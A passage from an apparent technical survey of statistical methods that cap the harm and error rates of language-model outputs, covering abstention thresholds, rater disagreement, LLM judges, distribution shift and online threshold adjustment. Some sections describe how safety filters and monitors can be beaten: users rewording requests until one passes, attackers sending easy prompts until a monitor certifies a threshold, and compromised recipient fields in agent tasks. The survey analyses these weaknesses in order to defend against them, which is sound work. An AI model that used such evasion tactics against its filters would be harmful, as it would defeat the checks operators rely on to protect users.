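With Llama 3.3 70B, both posterior sampling and a simplified version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter met their targets for factual accuracy. On mathematics problems, the filter very often left solutions incomplete once the target for fully correct answers reached 60 per cent, while the answers that posterior sampling released were more often complete as the target rose. On biographies, a GPT-5.4 judge rated posterior sampling higher when it gave an answer. The filter did better once abstentions were counted, because the judge preferred a heavily cut biography to none. The biographies that posterior sampling released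 were also slightly more likely to contain errors. Filtering therefore seems the better choice when the parts of an answer are useful separately, and choosing among whole answers seems better when they are not.

### Telling the model the threshold

Putting the threshold in the prompt and letting the model apply it would be much simpler. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, published in November 2026, tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

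The reply format affected abstention much more than the threshold t did. At t = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it. The models barely responded to t even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct.

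*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared this with a cutoff outside the model. The model always answered, then estimated the chance that its answer was right. The researcher corrected these estimates using labelled questions and released the answer only if the corrected estimate exceeded t. The last two columns show the average score minus t, where t is the score for always abstaining.

| t | Answered, threshold in prompt | Answered, external cutoff | Gain, threshold in prompt | Gain, external cutoff |
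|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The external cutoff was clearly better at t = 0.5, mainly because it released many more answers. At t = 0.75, the difference could be due to chance. The cutoff also depended on labels from similar questions. When the researcher fitted the correction on one trivia dataset and applied it to another with more obscure questions, the system did worse at t = 0.75 than one that always abstains. The cutoff also had no finite-sample guarantee, but an operator could add one with the methods described earlier.

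Training a model to follow stated thresholds didn't make it follow them reliably. After training at t = 0.5 and 0.9, one 7-billion-parameter model answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that should have allowed more answers. At 0.75 it answered 1 per cent, but this rose to over 93 per cent when the prompt also asked it to keep replies to a few words. A harmless change of wording shouldn't affect a safety control that much.

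Larger models may do better. Four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and 0.9 all still scored below a system that never answers. Stating the threshold takes almost no effort and may help, but an operator who needs a limit on errors or harm should still enforce it outside the model.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it adjusts | What it needs | What it controls | What the user gets instead of the original output |
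|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Arbitrage | Lead the primary needs to decide alone | A menu of replies, a guardian and its scores | Mean excess harm, by the guardian's scores | The guardian's choice from the shortlist |
| Prompt Risk Control | System prompt | Scored outputs under every candidate prompt | Mean or tail risk of the whole system | Nothing different, since it doesn't check single outputs |
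| Certified guardrail prompt | Guardrail's instructions | Labelled attacks and benign inputs | Share of attacks missed | A block |
| Conformal factuality | Cutoff for each claim | Answers with every claim labelled | Chance that any false claim remains | A shorter answer, possibly empty |
| C-SafeGen | Safety margin that triggers a rewrite | Access to generation and a guardrail | Mean risk, by the guardrail's scores | A rewritten passage |
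| Posterior sampling | Cutoff for whole answers | Many labelled answers per prompt | Mean error over all prompts | Another complete answer or an abstention |
| Threshold in the prompt | Instructions to the model | Nothing extra | Nothing guaranteed | The model's own abstention |

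## Whose ratings set the limit, and what if they are unreliable?

Every limit described so far applies to the recorded ratings, whether they come from experts, bored students or, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, a classifier. What a limit means for a user therefore depends on who or what produced the ratings and how the operator combined them.

### One objection in ten

The Jigsaw data come from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that closed in 2017. Raters placed each comment on a scale from "Not Toxic" to "Very Toxic", and the final label is the fraction who considered it toxic, according to *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024). Comments usually went to ten or fewer raters, but some went to more than 100, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023).

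The label therefore measures how many raters objected, not how strongly. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives the example of a comment, scored 0.83, that asks who would read a book by a woman. About five in six raters called it toxic, but they may have thought it far less bad than the worst comments. A mild insult that everyone recognises would score 1, while a threat in slang that only one rater in ten understands would score 0.1.

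Suppose ten people rate every released output, and each output gets one 1 and nine 0s. The average rating is always 0.1, whether the same person objects every time or the raters take turns objecting.

| Mean harm for | Same rater objects every time | Raters take turns objecting |
|---|---|---|
| The average rater | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The worst group, if the raters form five pairs | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The worst-off individual | 1 | 0.1 |

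An operator who stores only the averages can't tell these cases apart. A tail limit doesn't help, because every output has the same average rating, so CVaR is 0.1 at every β. One remedy is to keep the individual ratings and use one randomly chosen rater's score as the loss for each calibration prompt. Mean harm is still 0.1, but CVaR_0.9 is now 1 in both cases, since one loss in ten is a 1. If the raters resemble the users, these losses also better reflect the harm to whoever reads the answer, which is what the limit should cover.

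This still doesn't protect a particular group. If a group makes up a share w of the raters, a limit of α on the average rating across all raters only keeps the group's mean rating below α/w. For a group that makes up a tenth of the raters, with α = 0.05, that bound is 0.5.

The operator can instead compute a separate threshold from each group's ratings and use the lowest. With risk-controlling prediction sets, this keeps every group within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, and the operator doesn't need to divide δ among the groups. The lowest threshold is unsafe only if the threshold computed for the group that reaches the limit first as λ rises is too high, which has probability at most δ.

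This approach leads to more refusals, because the strictest group sets the threshold for everyone, and it requires more ratings. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) sampled 25,500 Civil Comments, of which a third mention African Americans, a third mention LGBTQ people, and a third mention neither. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reports that up to five raters from each of three pools (African American, LGBTQ and the general US population) labelled every comment, which makes up to 382,500 labels. An operator who only wants a threshold could use a few hundred outputs, as long as someone from every group rates each one.

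### A limit for each user

Certifying a limit for an individual would require that person's own ratings. For a 5 per cent limit on yes/no harm, each user would have to rate at least 59 outputs, and few would be willing to. Research on personal limits therefore estimates each user's tolerance from the available ratings, without certifying a limit.

Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people rated language-model responses from 0 to 100. They computed each user's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats:

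sensitivity = Σ d·τ / Σ d, with d = 1 − rating/100,

where τ is a response's Perspective score for that kind of toxicity and the sums run over the responses the user rated. Toxic responses that the user disliked raise the result.

The researchers then tried seven ways to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards each user's profile without retraining it. Some changed the prompt, some intervened while the model was writing, and some chose among finished answers. On 200 prompts, each run three times, they compared the Perspective scores of the model's answer with those of the response the user had rated highest. All seven methods narrowed the gap, by 28 to 47 per cent. Adding a safety instruction and examples to the prompt narrowed it most, but this mostly made the answers milder for everyone. Another method, which rewrote the user's prompt, moved answers further from mixed-race users' preferences, although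 the groups were small.

*Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs* (Slanina, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from the same project, studied the methods that choose among finished answers. The average gap was already small, at 0.020 on Perspective's scale of 0 to 1, and the best method reduced it to 0.014. For one low-compute method based on Detoxify, giving every user the same average profile produced a slightly smaller gap than using each user's own.

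Slanina did find a personal effect for the kinds of toxicity to which a user was more sensitive than most. With the Detoxify method, answers were more toxic in these respects than the user's preferred response 41.2 per cent of the time with the user's own profile, 42.8 per cent with the average profile and 44.5 per cent with a random other user's.

The sensitivity formula is also a doubtful measure of tolerance. Suppose one user sees two responses with toxicity 0 and 0.4, and rates the first 100 and the second 0. Another user sees only responses with toxicity 0.4 and rates them all 50. Both get a sensitivity of 0.4, although the second user has shown no aversion to toxicity. Slanina found that the profiles mostly reflect how much toxic content people saw, and only modestly how they reacted to it. PRISM therefore supports the view that people's limits differ, but we can't use these profiles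 to measure by how much. An operator who wants personal limits would do better to ask users directly.

### Small errors and rare ones

Raters also make mistakes by their own standards. If the recorded ratings understate the true ones by at most ε, true mean harm is at most ε above the recorded mean. The same bound holds for CVaR, because raising each loss by at most ε raises each quantile by at most ε. The operator can allow for these errors by calibrating to α − ε.

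Rare gross errors can do far more damage in the tail. Suppose the system releases every output and the raters gave all of them a 0:

| Error in the ratings | True mean | True CVaR_0.9 | True CVaR_0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output is 0.01 worse than recorded | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One output in 100 should have been rated 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

If the ratings understate harm by e on average, the true CVaR_β can exceed the one calculated from the ratings by as much as e/(1 − β). Underrated harm does no damage if the threshold blocks the output, so an operator who can get second ratings for only some outputs should choose those likely to be released.

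Random errors usually make the system too cautious instead. If 4 per cent of outputs are harmful and the raters get one label in ten wrong at random, they mark 13.2 per cent as harmful (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1). Most of the mistakes fall on harmless outputs because most outputs are harmless.

Wrong labels can make a system abstain much more often. In a multiple-choice test reported in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, flipping 10 per cent of the calibration labels cut the share of questions answered from 85 to 8.5 per cent, though no run broke the risk limit. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks claims in a model's descriptions of images, flipping up to 15 per cent of the labels raised abstention from 25 to 77 per cent.

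Raters' errors are more dangerous when they overlook harm than when they mark harmless outputs as harmful. If raters overlook three harmful outputs in ten and never mark a harmless one, a recorded rate of 5 per cent means a true rate of 7.1 per cent. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that systematic bias could lead to a threshold that is too permissive. Hiring more raters won't help if they all overlook the same things. Similarly, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that adjusting a classifier's probabilities to match its annotators' agreement can make them less well calibrated to the true labels.

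### Same certificate, different label

The clearest measurement of how much the label matters comes from another task, turning questions into SQL database queries. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that wrote 50 queries for each of 508 questions. The system abstained if too few queries gave the same result. Conformal risk control set the cutoff so that the system would answer at most 10 per cent of all questions wrongly.

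The usual way to label an answer is to run its query and a reference query on one database and compare the results. This is lenient because queries with different meanings can happen to return the same table. A stricter test requires the results to match on dozens of databases. Using the stricter labels raised the measured risk of the same thresholds by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points across four models and two ways of splitting the data.

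Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two of the models without seeing either label:

| Who decides what is wrong | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One database | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Many databases | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

(The experts' figures come from one run of each model, and the others are averages over three.)

The risk was within the certified limit when measured with the labels used for certification, but with the experts' labels it was about twice the limit for one model and not much less for the other. The stricter test gave a figure closer to the experts' for both models, but it often disagreed with them about individual answers. The experts judged 15 to 18 per cent of the answers it accepted to be wrong, and only 36 to 37 per cent of those it rejected. It seems to have rejected many of the others because the questions were vague or the reference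 queries were faulty. The choice of rater probably matters at least as much for harmfulness, which has no reference answer to compare with.

Liu and colleagues also found that a confidence score computed from one set of databases always looked better when they evaluated it with labels from the same databases. An operator should therefore avoid using the same model to produce both the machine score and the ratings.

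### Letting a judge do some of the rating

A language model can still replace some of the raters if the operator measures its mistakes against people's ratings. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method in which the model predicts which of two responses to a prompt people prefer, and abstains unless its confidence is above a cutoff. The operator sets the cutoff by fixed-sequence testing on human-labelled comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model then agrees with people on at least a fraction 1 − α of the comparisons it decides.

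To measure confidence, the researchers prompt the judge up to five times, each time with a different set of human-labelled examples, and average its answers. A cheap model judges first, and stronger models take over only when its confidence is too low. They tested this on part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations in which users chose the better of two responses. GPT-4 agreed with the users on about 78 per cent of comparisons when it decided all of them. With abstention, the method decided almost 80 per cent of comparisons and achieved over 80 per cent agreement on those. When the target was 85 per cent agreement, it decided 63 per cent of comparisons and met the target in 91 per cent of 1,000 random splits, above the 90 per cent required by δ = 0.1. Each split used 500 human-labelled comparisons for calibration.

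The Chatbot Arena data have one vote per comparison, so agreement in this test meant agreement with a single user. Jung and colleagues also collected three to five votes on each comparison. On average, 90 per cent of voters agreed with the majority when the judge gave a verdict, but only 82 per cent did when it abstained. Leaving the disputed cases to people is sensible, but it makes a high agreement rate less informative about the outputs for which the choice of rater matters most.

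In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) show the judge each pair in both orders to reduce its bias towards whichever response comes first. They use the largest cutoff at which the number of errors in the calibration set is at most α times the number of accepted comparisons, minus 1. With α set to 10 per cent, the average error among accepted comparisons was 9.7 to 9.9 per cent on three benchmarks. Each test used 1,000 human-labelled comparisons for calibration.

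The paper's theorem, which bounds the error rate among accepted comparisons at α, is false in general because the largest cutoff that passes may have passed by chance, as with *LEC*. Suppose the judge is wrong on 25 per cent of comparisons and its uncertainty score is useless. With α = 0.10, the rule accepts some comparisons whenever the judge is right on the ten calibration cases with the lowest uncertainty, which happens with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent. A quarter of the new comparisons it accepts will then be wrong. The fixed-sequence test of Jung and colleagues is safer.

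Both methods only show which of two responses people prefer, the kind of data that reward models learn from. The preferred response may still be vile, since both may be. The judge would have to label single outputs as harmful or harmless to fill in a calibration set, and the operator could set its cutoff in the same way. But 80 per cent agreement would be far too low for a 5 per cent limit on harm, because the wrong labels could all be harmful outputs marked harmless.

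### Correcting for the judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, accept every verdict and correct for the judge's mistakes. People and the judge both label a small sample of outputs, which gives estimates of two rates: the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of harmless ones that it flags. The judge then labels a much larger sample alone. If the true share of harmful outputs is exactly α, the judge should flag a share

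α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

The model passes if the judge flags fewer than this by a margin that allows for sampling error in the large sample and in both estimated rates.

For example, people label 500 outputs and find 20 harmful. The judge flags 18 of these and 24 of the 480 harmless ones, so its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.05. If at most 5 per cent of outputs may be harmful, the limit on the judge's flag rate, α′, is 0.0925. With 10,000 further outputs and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.017, so the judge may flag at most 7.5 per cent of them. That corresponds to a true harm rate of 3.0 per cent.

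The human labels alone would have done slightly better. By the same normal approximation, a test on just the 500 outputs passes if the observed harm rate is below 3.4 per cent. The judge doesn't help here because harm is rare and most of the judge's flags are false alarms. If it had flagged only five of the harmless outputs, the threshold with the judge would rise from 3.0 to 3.9 per cent, and the judge would be worth using. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when a judge is worth using.

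The method kept false certification near the intended 5 per cent in tests on Jigsaw comments and PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers claim a finite-sample guarantee in the abstract, but their theorem has an error term that vanishes only as the number of samples grows, and they warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare. They also treat the human label as the single correct answer and leave disagreement among people to future work.

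The procedure certifies a whole model, but an operator could use it to test one fixed threshold. People would need to label outputs the threshold releases, since the judge may well miss more harm in those than in the blatant cases the threshold blocks.

### Matching the distribution of human scores

A less demanding adjustment brings the distribution of the judge's scores closer to that of human scores. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, replace each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. If the judge gives its top mark to 30 per cent of outputs and people give it to only 10 per cent, the method lowers some of the judge's top marks. In tests with four judges on five datasets, this reduced the typical distance between the two distributions by 28 per cent. The adjusted scores matched the human score exactly about 55 per cent of the time on a five-point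 scale. The rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494 because the adjustment does not change the order of the judge's scores.

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, show that one of these goals can be met without the other. They used human scores for just 32 conversations between people to put several judges on a common scale. The same adjustment made the judges' score distributions several times more alike on 200 new conversations about booking flights, most of them with AI voice agents. But when the judges had to decide which of two agents had handled the task better, most did no better than a rule that always picks the shorter conversation. That rule was right 65 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 84 per cent of the time.

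Matching the overall distribution of human ratings isn't enough to make a judge's ratings reliable for choosing a threshold. Suppose people rate two outputs 1 and 0, and the judge rates them 0 and 1. The distributions are identical, so the judge's ratings give the correct mean harm for the unfiltered model, 0.5. But if the threshold releases only the first output, a calibration set that uses the judge's ratings will show no harm, even though people gave that output the worst possible rating.

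## What happens when prompts or users change after calibration?

Even perfect ratings describe only the prompts that people rated. If the mix of prompts shifts, a threshold that kept harm within the limit at calibration may no longer do so. An operator can keep adjusting the threshold as new ratings arrive, but the best-studied ways of doing this limit harm only over the long run.

### When the harder group grows

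Suppose 80 per cent of a chatbot's prompts are in English and 20 per cent in Hindi, and the classifier misses more abuse in Hindi. At the calibrated threshold, mean harm is 2 per cent over the English prompts and 17 per cent over the Hindi ones. The overall mean is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.17, or 5 per cent, which just meets the limit. If Hindi grows to half of all prompts, the overall mean rises to 9.5 per cent, even though mean harm in each language stays the same.

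Mean harm for Hindi speakers was over three times the limit from the start, but averaging it with harm on the English prompts hid this. As with groups of raters, an overall limit of α allows mean harm of up to α/p in a group that supplies a share p of the prompts, or 25 per cent here.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that when AI agents fill in the fields of emails and payments, a limit on the share of all fields compromised can allow a much higher share among the fields that decide who receives something. These recipient fields were about 12 per cent of the total, so a 1 per cent overall limit could allow about 8 per cent of them to be compromised. In one test with a 10 per cent overall limit, only 2.9 per cent of all fields were compromised, but these included every recipient field that was attacked.

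Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, measured the effect of the question mix on streams of 60,000 questions drawn from a trivia collection and Google searches. They set a limit of 10 per cent wrong among the answers released. With GPT-5.4, the error rate was 7.0 per cent when the harder Google questions made up a fifth of the stream and 13.8 per cent when they made up four-fifths. The error rate within each collection hardly changed, at 16 to 21 per cent for the Google questions and 5 to 7 per cent for trivia. Their method adjusts its threshold throughout the stream, so adjustment alone doesn't protect the harder group.

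### A threshold for each group

The operator can instead calibrate a separate threshold for each language. If mean harm is at most α in both groups, it is at most α in any mix of them, whichever group grows.

This doesn't work for CVaR. Suppose every output in one group is rated 0.5. In a second group, 10 per cent of outputs are rated 1 and the rest 0. CVaR_0.8 is 0.5 in both groups. In an equal mix, the worst 20 per cent of outputs consist of 5 per cent rated 1 and 15 per cent rated 0.5, so CVaR_0.8 rises to 0.625. The operator can avoid this by using the same fixed t for every group in the bound described earlier, which turns the CVaR limit into a limit on a mean.

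Separate thresholds need more ratings, since each group needs at least 59 prompts for a 5 per cent limit on yes/no harm. If the operator wants the limits in ten groups to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, dividing δ by ten raises this to 104 per group, or 1,040 in total. A random sample would need about 5,900 prompts to include 59 from a group that makes up 1 per cent of traffic, so sampling each group directly takes far fewer prompts.

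Some groups have too few ratings for a strict limit of their own. With conformal risk control, the lowest limit an operator can set for a group with n ratings is 1/(n + 1). Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 calibration examples of recipient fields per model, enough for a 1 per cent limit, but never more than 22 of fields containing passwords or other credentials. They pool such rare groups, which guarantees the limit for the pool on average, but one group can still exceed it if others fall below it.

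The system also has to identify which group a new prompt belongs to. This is easy when groups are defined by language, but much harder when a group is, for example, people in distress.

### Reweighting the old ratings

If only the frequencies of prompts have changed, the operator can reuse the old ratings by *importance weighting*. Each calibration prompt x gets the weight

w(x) = how often such prompts arrive now / how often they arrived in calibration.

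Suppose the calibration set had 800 English prompts with 16 harmful releases and 200 Hindi prompts with 34. If Hindi then grows from 20 to 50 per cent of prompts, the operator gives each Hindi prompt a weight of 2.5 and each English one 0.625. The weighted total of harmful releases is 16 × 0.625 + 34 × 2.5 = 95, or 9.5 per cent of 1,000, which matches the rate under the new mix of prompts. The operator then lowers the threshold until the weighted total is within the limit.

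The conformal risk control rule changes only slightly. It reserves room for the next prompt's worst possible loss, multiplied by that prompt's weight:

(Σ w_i L_i(λ) + w_next) / (Σ w_i + w_next) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the weighted calibration harm can total at most 49.4 if the next prompt is in English and 47.6 if it is in Hindi.

Weighting assumes that a given prompt is as likely to lead to harm as before. The calibration set must also include every kind of new prompt, because weighting can't replace missing ratings of, say, Tamil prompts. The operator also needs to know the weights. With two languages, the operator can calculate them by counting the prompts in each. With free text, the operator usually has to estimate them by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, and errors in those estimates can make the threshold unsafe.

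Large weights also reduce the effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw². In this example it is 640 instead of 1,000, and it would fall to 308 if Hindi grew to 80 per cent of prompts.

Weighting also has limits that better estimates can't remove. One group can still suffer excess harm that the weighted average doesn't show. Khosravi and Huo (2026) note in *Conformal Selective Acting* that methods that reweight a changing stream give a guarantee that holds at each moment separately, but not at all moments together. Kotte points out that weighting also can't avoid the refusal floor.

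### What else might have changed

Importance weighting doesn't help if the model, the classifier or the raters have changed. Some of the old data may still be useful, though:

| What changed | What the operator can reuse | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of prompts | Outputs, ratings and machine scores | The new frequencies |
| Classifier | Outputs and ratings | New machine scores for the same outputs |
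| Raters or their standards | Outputs and machine scores | New ratings of the same outputs |
| Language model | Prompts | New outputs, scores and ratings |
| Users who adapt to the filter | Very little | Ratings from live traffic |

Users who adapt are the hardest case because their prompts depend on the threshold. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer past the filter. Someone who rewords the request 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If that person posts the successful wording online, it may soon make up a large share of traffic. Recalibrating on last week's prompts will block that wording, but attackers can look for another.

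### Adjusting the threshold as ratings arrive

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops the assumption that future prompts resemble past ones. In a version for harm, the operator observes the loss L_t after each round t and moves the threshold:

λ_(t+1) = λ_t − γ(L_t − α).

The step size γ controls how fast the threshold moves. With α = 0.05, a harmless release raises the threshold by 0.05γ and an output rated 1 lowers it by 0.95γ. The threshold therefore stays level on average when one round in 20 causes harm.

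Adding up all the moves over T rounds gives

average loss = α + (λ_1 − λ_(T+1)) / (γT).

The threshold can't fall far below 0, because once it drops below 0 the system refuses everything, the loss is 0, and the threshold rises again. With a starting threshold of λ_1 = 0.5 and a step size of γ = 0.05, average harm over T rounds can exceed the limit by at most about 11/T, or 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. This bound holds even if an attacker chooses every prompt.

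### Adjusting for the worst outputs

This argument works because mean harm is a sum of losses from separate rounds. CVaR isn't, since whether a loss belongs to the worst 15 per cent depends on all the others. The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues gets around this with the formula used earlier for a fixed sample, which they apply to the record of losses R_1, …, R_T:

CVaR_β = the minimum over c of (1/T) Σ [ c + max(R_t − c, 0)/(1 − β) ].

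For any fixed c, this is an average over rounds. The best c is roughly the β-quantile of the losses, which the operator knows only at the end, so the method keeps a running guess, c_t. In each round it computes a *surrogate loss*,

ℓ_t = c_t + max(R_t − c_t, 0)/(1 − β),

and makes two updates. The outer update moves the threshold as before, but with the surrogate in place of the loss:

λ_(t+1) = λ_t − γ(ℓ_t − α).

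The inner update chooses the c between 0 and 1 that would have given the lowest total surrogate loss so far, plus a penalty that pulls it towards 0.5:

c_(t+1) minimises √q_t · (c − 0.5)² + Σ_(s≤t) [ c + max(R_s − c, 0)/(1 − β) ].

The penalty keeps c from changing sharply when there is little data. Its strength depends on q_t, which starts at the larger of 1 and (β/(1 − β))². q_t grows by (β/(1 − β))² when the loss exceeds the current guess and by 1 otherwise, so the operator doesn't have to tune a step size for c.

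Suppose β = 0.85, α = 0.1, γ = 0.05, c = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, and the system releases an output rated 0.8. The loss exceeds c by 0.3. Dividing this by 1 − β = 0.15 gives 2, and adding c gives a surrogate loss of 2.5. The threshold λ therefore falls by 0.05 × (2.5 − 0.1) = 0.12, to 0.38. If this is the first round, c rises to 0.8.

The threshold λ then keeps falling for a while, even if every later output is harmless. With a loss of 0, the surrogate equals c, and λ rises only when c is below 0.1. Reaching that point would take 13 more rounds, and by then λ would be about 0.13. An operator can therefore expect many refusals at the start.

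### The 1/√T guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of prompts and losses,

CVaR_β of the first T losses ≤ α + C/√T,

where C depends on the settings but not on T. The outer update keeps the average surrogate loss close to α. That average can differ from the true CVaR because c_t keeps changing, but the inner update limits the difference to the order of 1/√T. The proof doesn't require the loss to rise with λ. It only needs the losses to have known limits and the system to refuse everything when λ is below 0.

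The excess CVaR shrinks much more slowly than the 1/T rate for mean harm, and the constant is large. With the settings above, the proven bound on CVaR is still about 0.29 after 10,000 rounds, almost three times the limit. Guaranteeing a CVaR within 0.01 of the limit would take over three million rounds. On real traffic, the CVaR should be much lower than this worst-case bound.

The guarantee also applies only to the record as a whole. A CVaR_0.85 of 0.1 over 10,000 rounds allows 150 outputs rated 1, and all 150 could come in one afternoon or go to the same group of users.

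Each update needs a human rating, which arrives after the user has already seen the output. In the version Chen and colleagues tested, the loss is the worst rating among the candidates that passed, so people would have to rate several outputs per round. An operator could collect ratings for only a random sample of rounds and update the threshold after those, but the theorem would then cover only the rated rounds.

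### The test on Llama 3.2 3B

In their toxicity test, the researchers again used Detoxify's scores in place of human ratings, with a retrained copy as the machine score.

They ran three kinds of stream. In one, responses came evenly from across the range of machine scores. In another, high-scoring responses became steadily more common, and in the third they also became more or less common in sudden jumps. The researchers set the limit at 0.1, used the same β and γ as in the example above, and discarded the first 100 rounds.

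The method brought CVaR close to the limit in all three streams, with larger swings in the two that changed. Its threshold stayed fairly level in the steady stream and fell substantially in the others. The fixed L-statistic threshold tended to be too cautious. The test therefore shows that adjusting the threshold can avoid needless refusals, but not that a fixed threshold becomes unsafe.

The simulated shift was also fairly easy to handle because it made outputs with high machine scores more common, and a threshold blocks those outputs. An increase in implicit insults with low scores would be a harder test.

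Chen and colleagues also tested the method on real changes by using it to divide money between US shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. Tail losses rose sharply in the 2008 crisis and after the pandemic began when the split was fixed, but stayed near the limit, with moderate swings, when the method adjusted the split.

### Sixteen failed transfers

Kotte's results look much worse for adaptive thresholds. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example moving from names in news articles to names in social media posts, or from trivia to Google questions. The limit was 10 per cent error among released outputs, but the models' average error on the new datasets was between 40 and 84 per cent.

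Fixed thresholds broke the limit in 14 of 16 transfers, and so did adaptive conformal inference at all seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. In the exceptions, the methods released almost nothing. A third method, a monitor that also receives ratings of withheld outputs, never broke the limit, but only because it certified no threshold and withheld every output.

Kotte's results are weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general. Kotte's method releases an output if its confidence is above the threshold, but the printed update lowers the threshold after an error, which makes the system more permissive when it should become more cautious. The results are consistent with this mistake, since the adaptive method refused at most 10 per cent of cases in 8 of the 16 transfers, even though the models were wrong at least 40 per cent of the time.

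A correct update would probably have failed to meet this limit too, because it controls harm over all prompts, while Kotte measured error only among answers. The error rate among answers can be much higher than the harm rate over all prompts.

Adaptive thresholds did much better when the change was gradual. When Kotte split datasets by their original order, so that topics drifted over time, fixed thresholds broke the limit in 15 of 25 configurations and adaptive ones in one. These figures come from an earlier run and are hard to reconcile with the update rule printed in the paper, so the code may have differed from it.

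Kotte also argues that a system that learns only from released outputs can't guarantee a limit on the error among those outputs at every moment, because an attacker can make the first release harmful, which puts the error at 100 per cent. Rating withheld outputs doesn't fully solve this. An attacker could send easy prompts until the monitor certifies a threshold, then make the first release harmful. The monitor's theorem doesn't cover this attack because it limits average risk over all outputs that score well enough to pass, including those the monitor withheld while collecting evidence.

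### Learning only from what users see

Most operators get feedback only on answers they release, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lee and colleagues designed their method for this situation. It keeps a weight for each of 1,000 thresholds. In each round, it picks a threshold at random according to the weights, then lowers the weights of thresholds that would have led to errors or needless refusals.

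One rating gives information about many thresholds. If the system releases an answer with a confidence of 0.7, the user's rating applies to every threshold up to 0.7, because the system would have released the answer at any of them. The excess over the limit then shrinks with 1/√T, as it would if the system also received ratings of withheld answers. After 60,000 questions, the bound still allows an excess of about five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, or more if the system refuses some questions. The 13.8 per cent error rate in the mixed stream is consistent with this bound.

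The researchers also simulated users who adapt, using a language model that was given the filter's past decisions and chose questions to cause errors. It began with hard questions, which made the system refuse more often. It then mixed questions that GPT-5.4 answered incorrectly with high confidence and questions it answered correctly with low confidence. The error rate among released answers stayed within the 20 per cent limit over 15,000 rounds.

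In the main question-answering tests, a smaller GPT model judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's about 92 per cent of the time. A user's thumbs-up can be a reasonable sign that an answer is correct, but it is a poor measure of harm, because someone who asks for an insulting message about a colleague may like the result even if it hurts the colleague.

### A limit that holds at every moment

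A hospital may be unable to accept a bad first month in exchange for a good yearly average. Khosravi and Huo address this with the betting game described earlier. They run one game for each of 15 thresholds and use the most permissive threshold whose gambler has won enough. If a threshold is unsafe, its gambler has only a small chance of ever winning that much, so the operator can check after every output without weakening the guarantee.

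With high probability, the error rate among released outputs never rises above α plus a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number released. Developers can keep training the model between rounds without losing this guarantee, provided the risk at each threshold doesn't drift too quickly.

The method never broke the limit in 480 test streams from eight benchmarks. It also stayed within the limit in 160 streams, across 16 settings, with deliberately unfavourable orderings, but it refused everything in 9 of those settings. Adaptive conformal inference broke the limit in 135 of the 160 streams, although it only guarantees a long-run average.

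The tests used automatic checks that always give the same verdict on the same answer, such as whether it matches a known solution. The method needs a verdict even on withheld outputs, so human raters would struggle to keep up. Khosravi and Huo describe a version that checks only a share of rounds, which would be more practical for an operator who wants to limit human-rated harm.

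## How do these methods compare with RLHF and reward models?

Unlike the methods described so far, RLHF changes the model. It can make a model much less harmful before anyone sets a threshold, but it does so by training the model to increase a learned score, and a high score doesn't guarantee that human-rated harm stays below a given limit.

### From preferences to rewards

A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt x and mark the one they prefer. The *Bradley-Terry model* turns these choices into rewards by assuming that

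P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x, y) − u(x, y′)))),

where u is the reward and higher is better. With rewards of 2 and 1, people should prefer the first response 73 per cent of the time. Developers train the reward model to give the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made.

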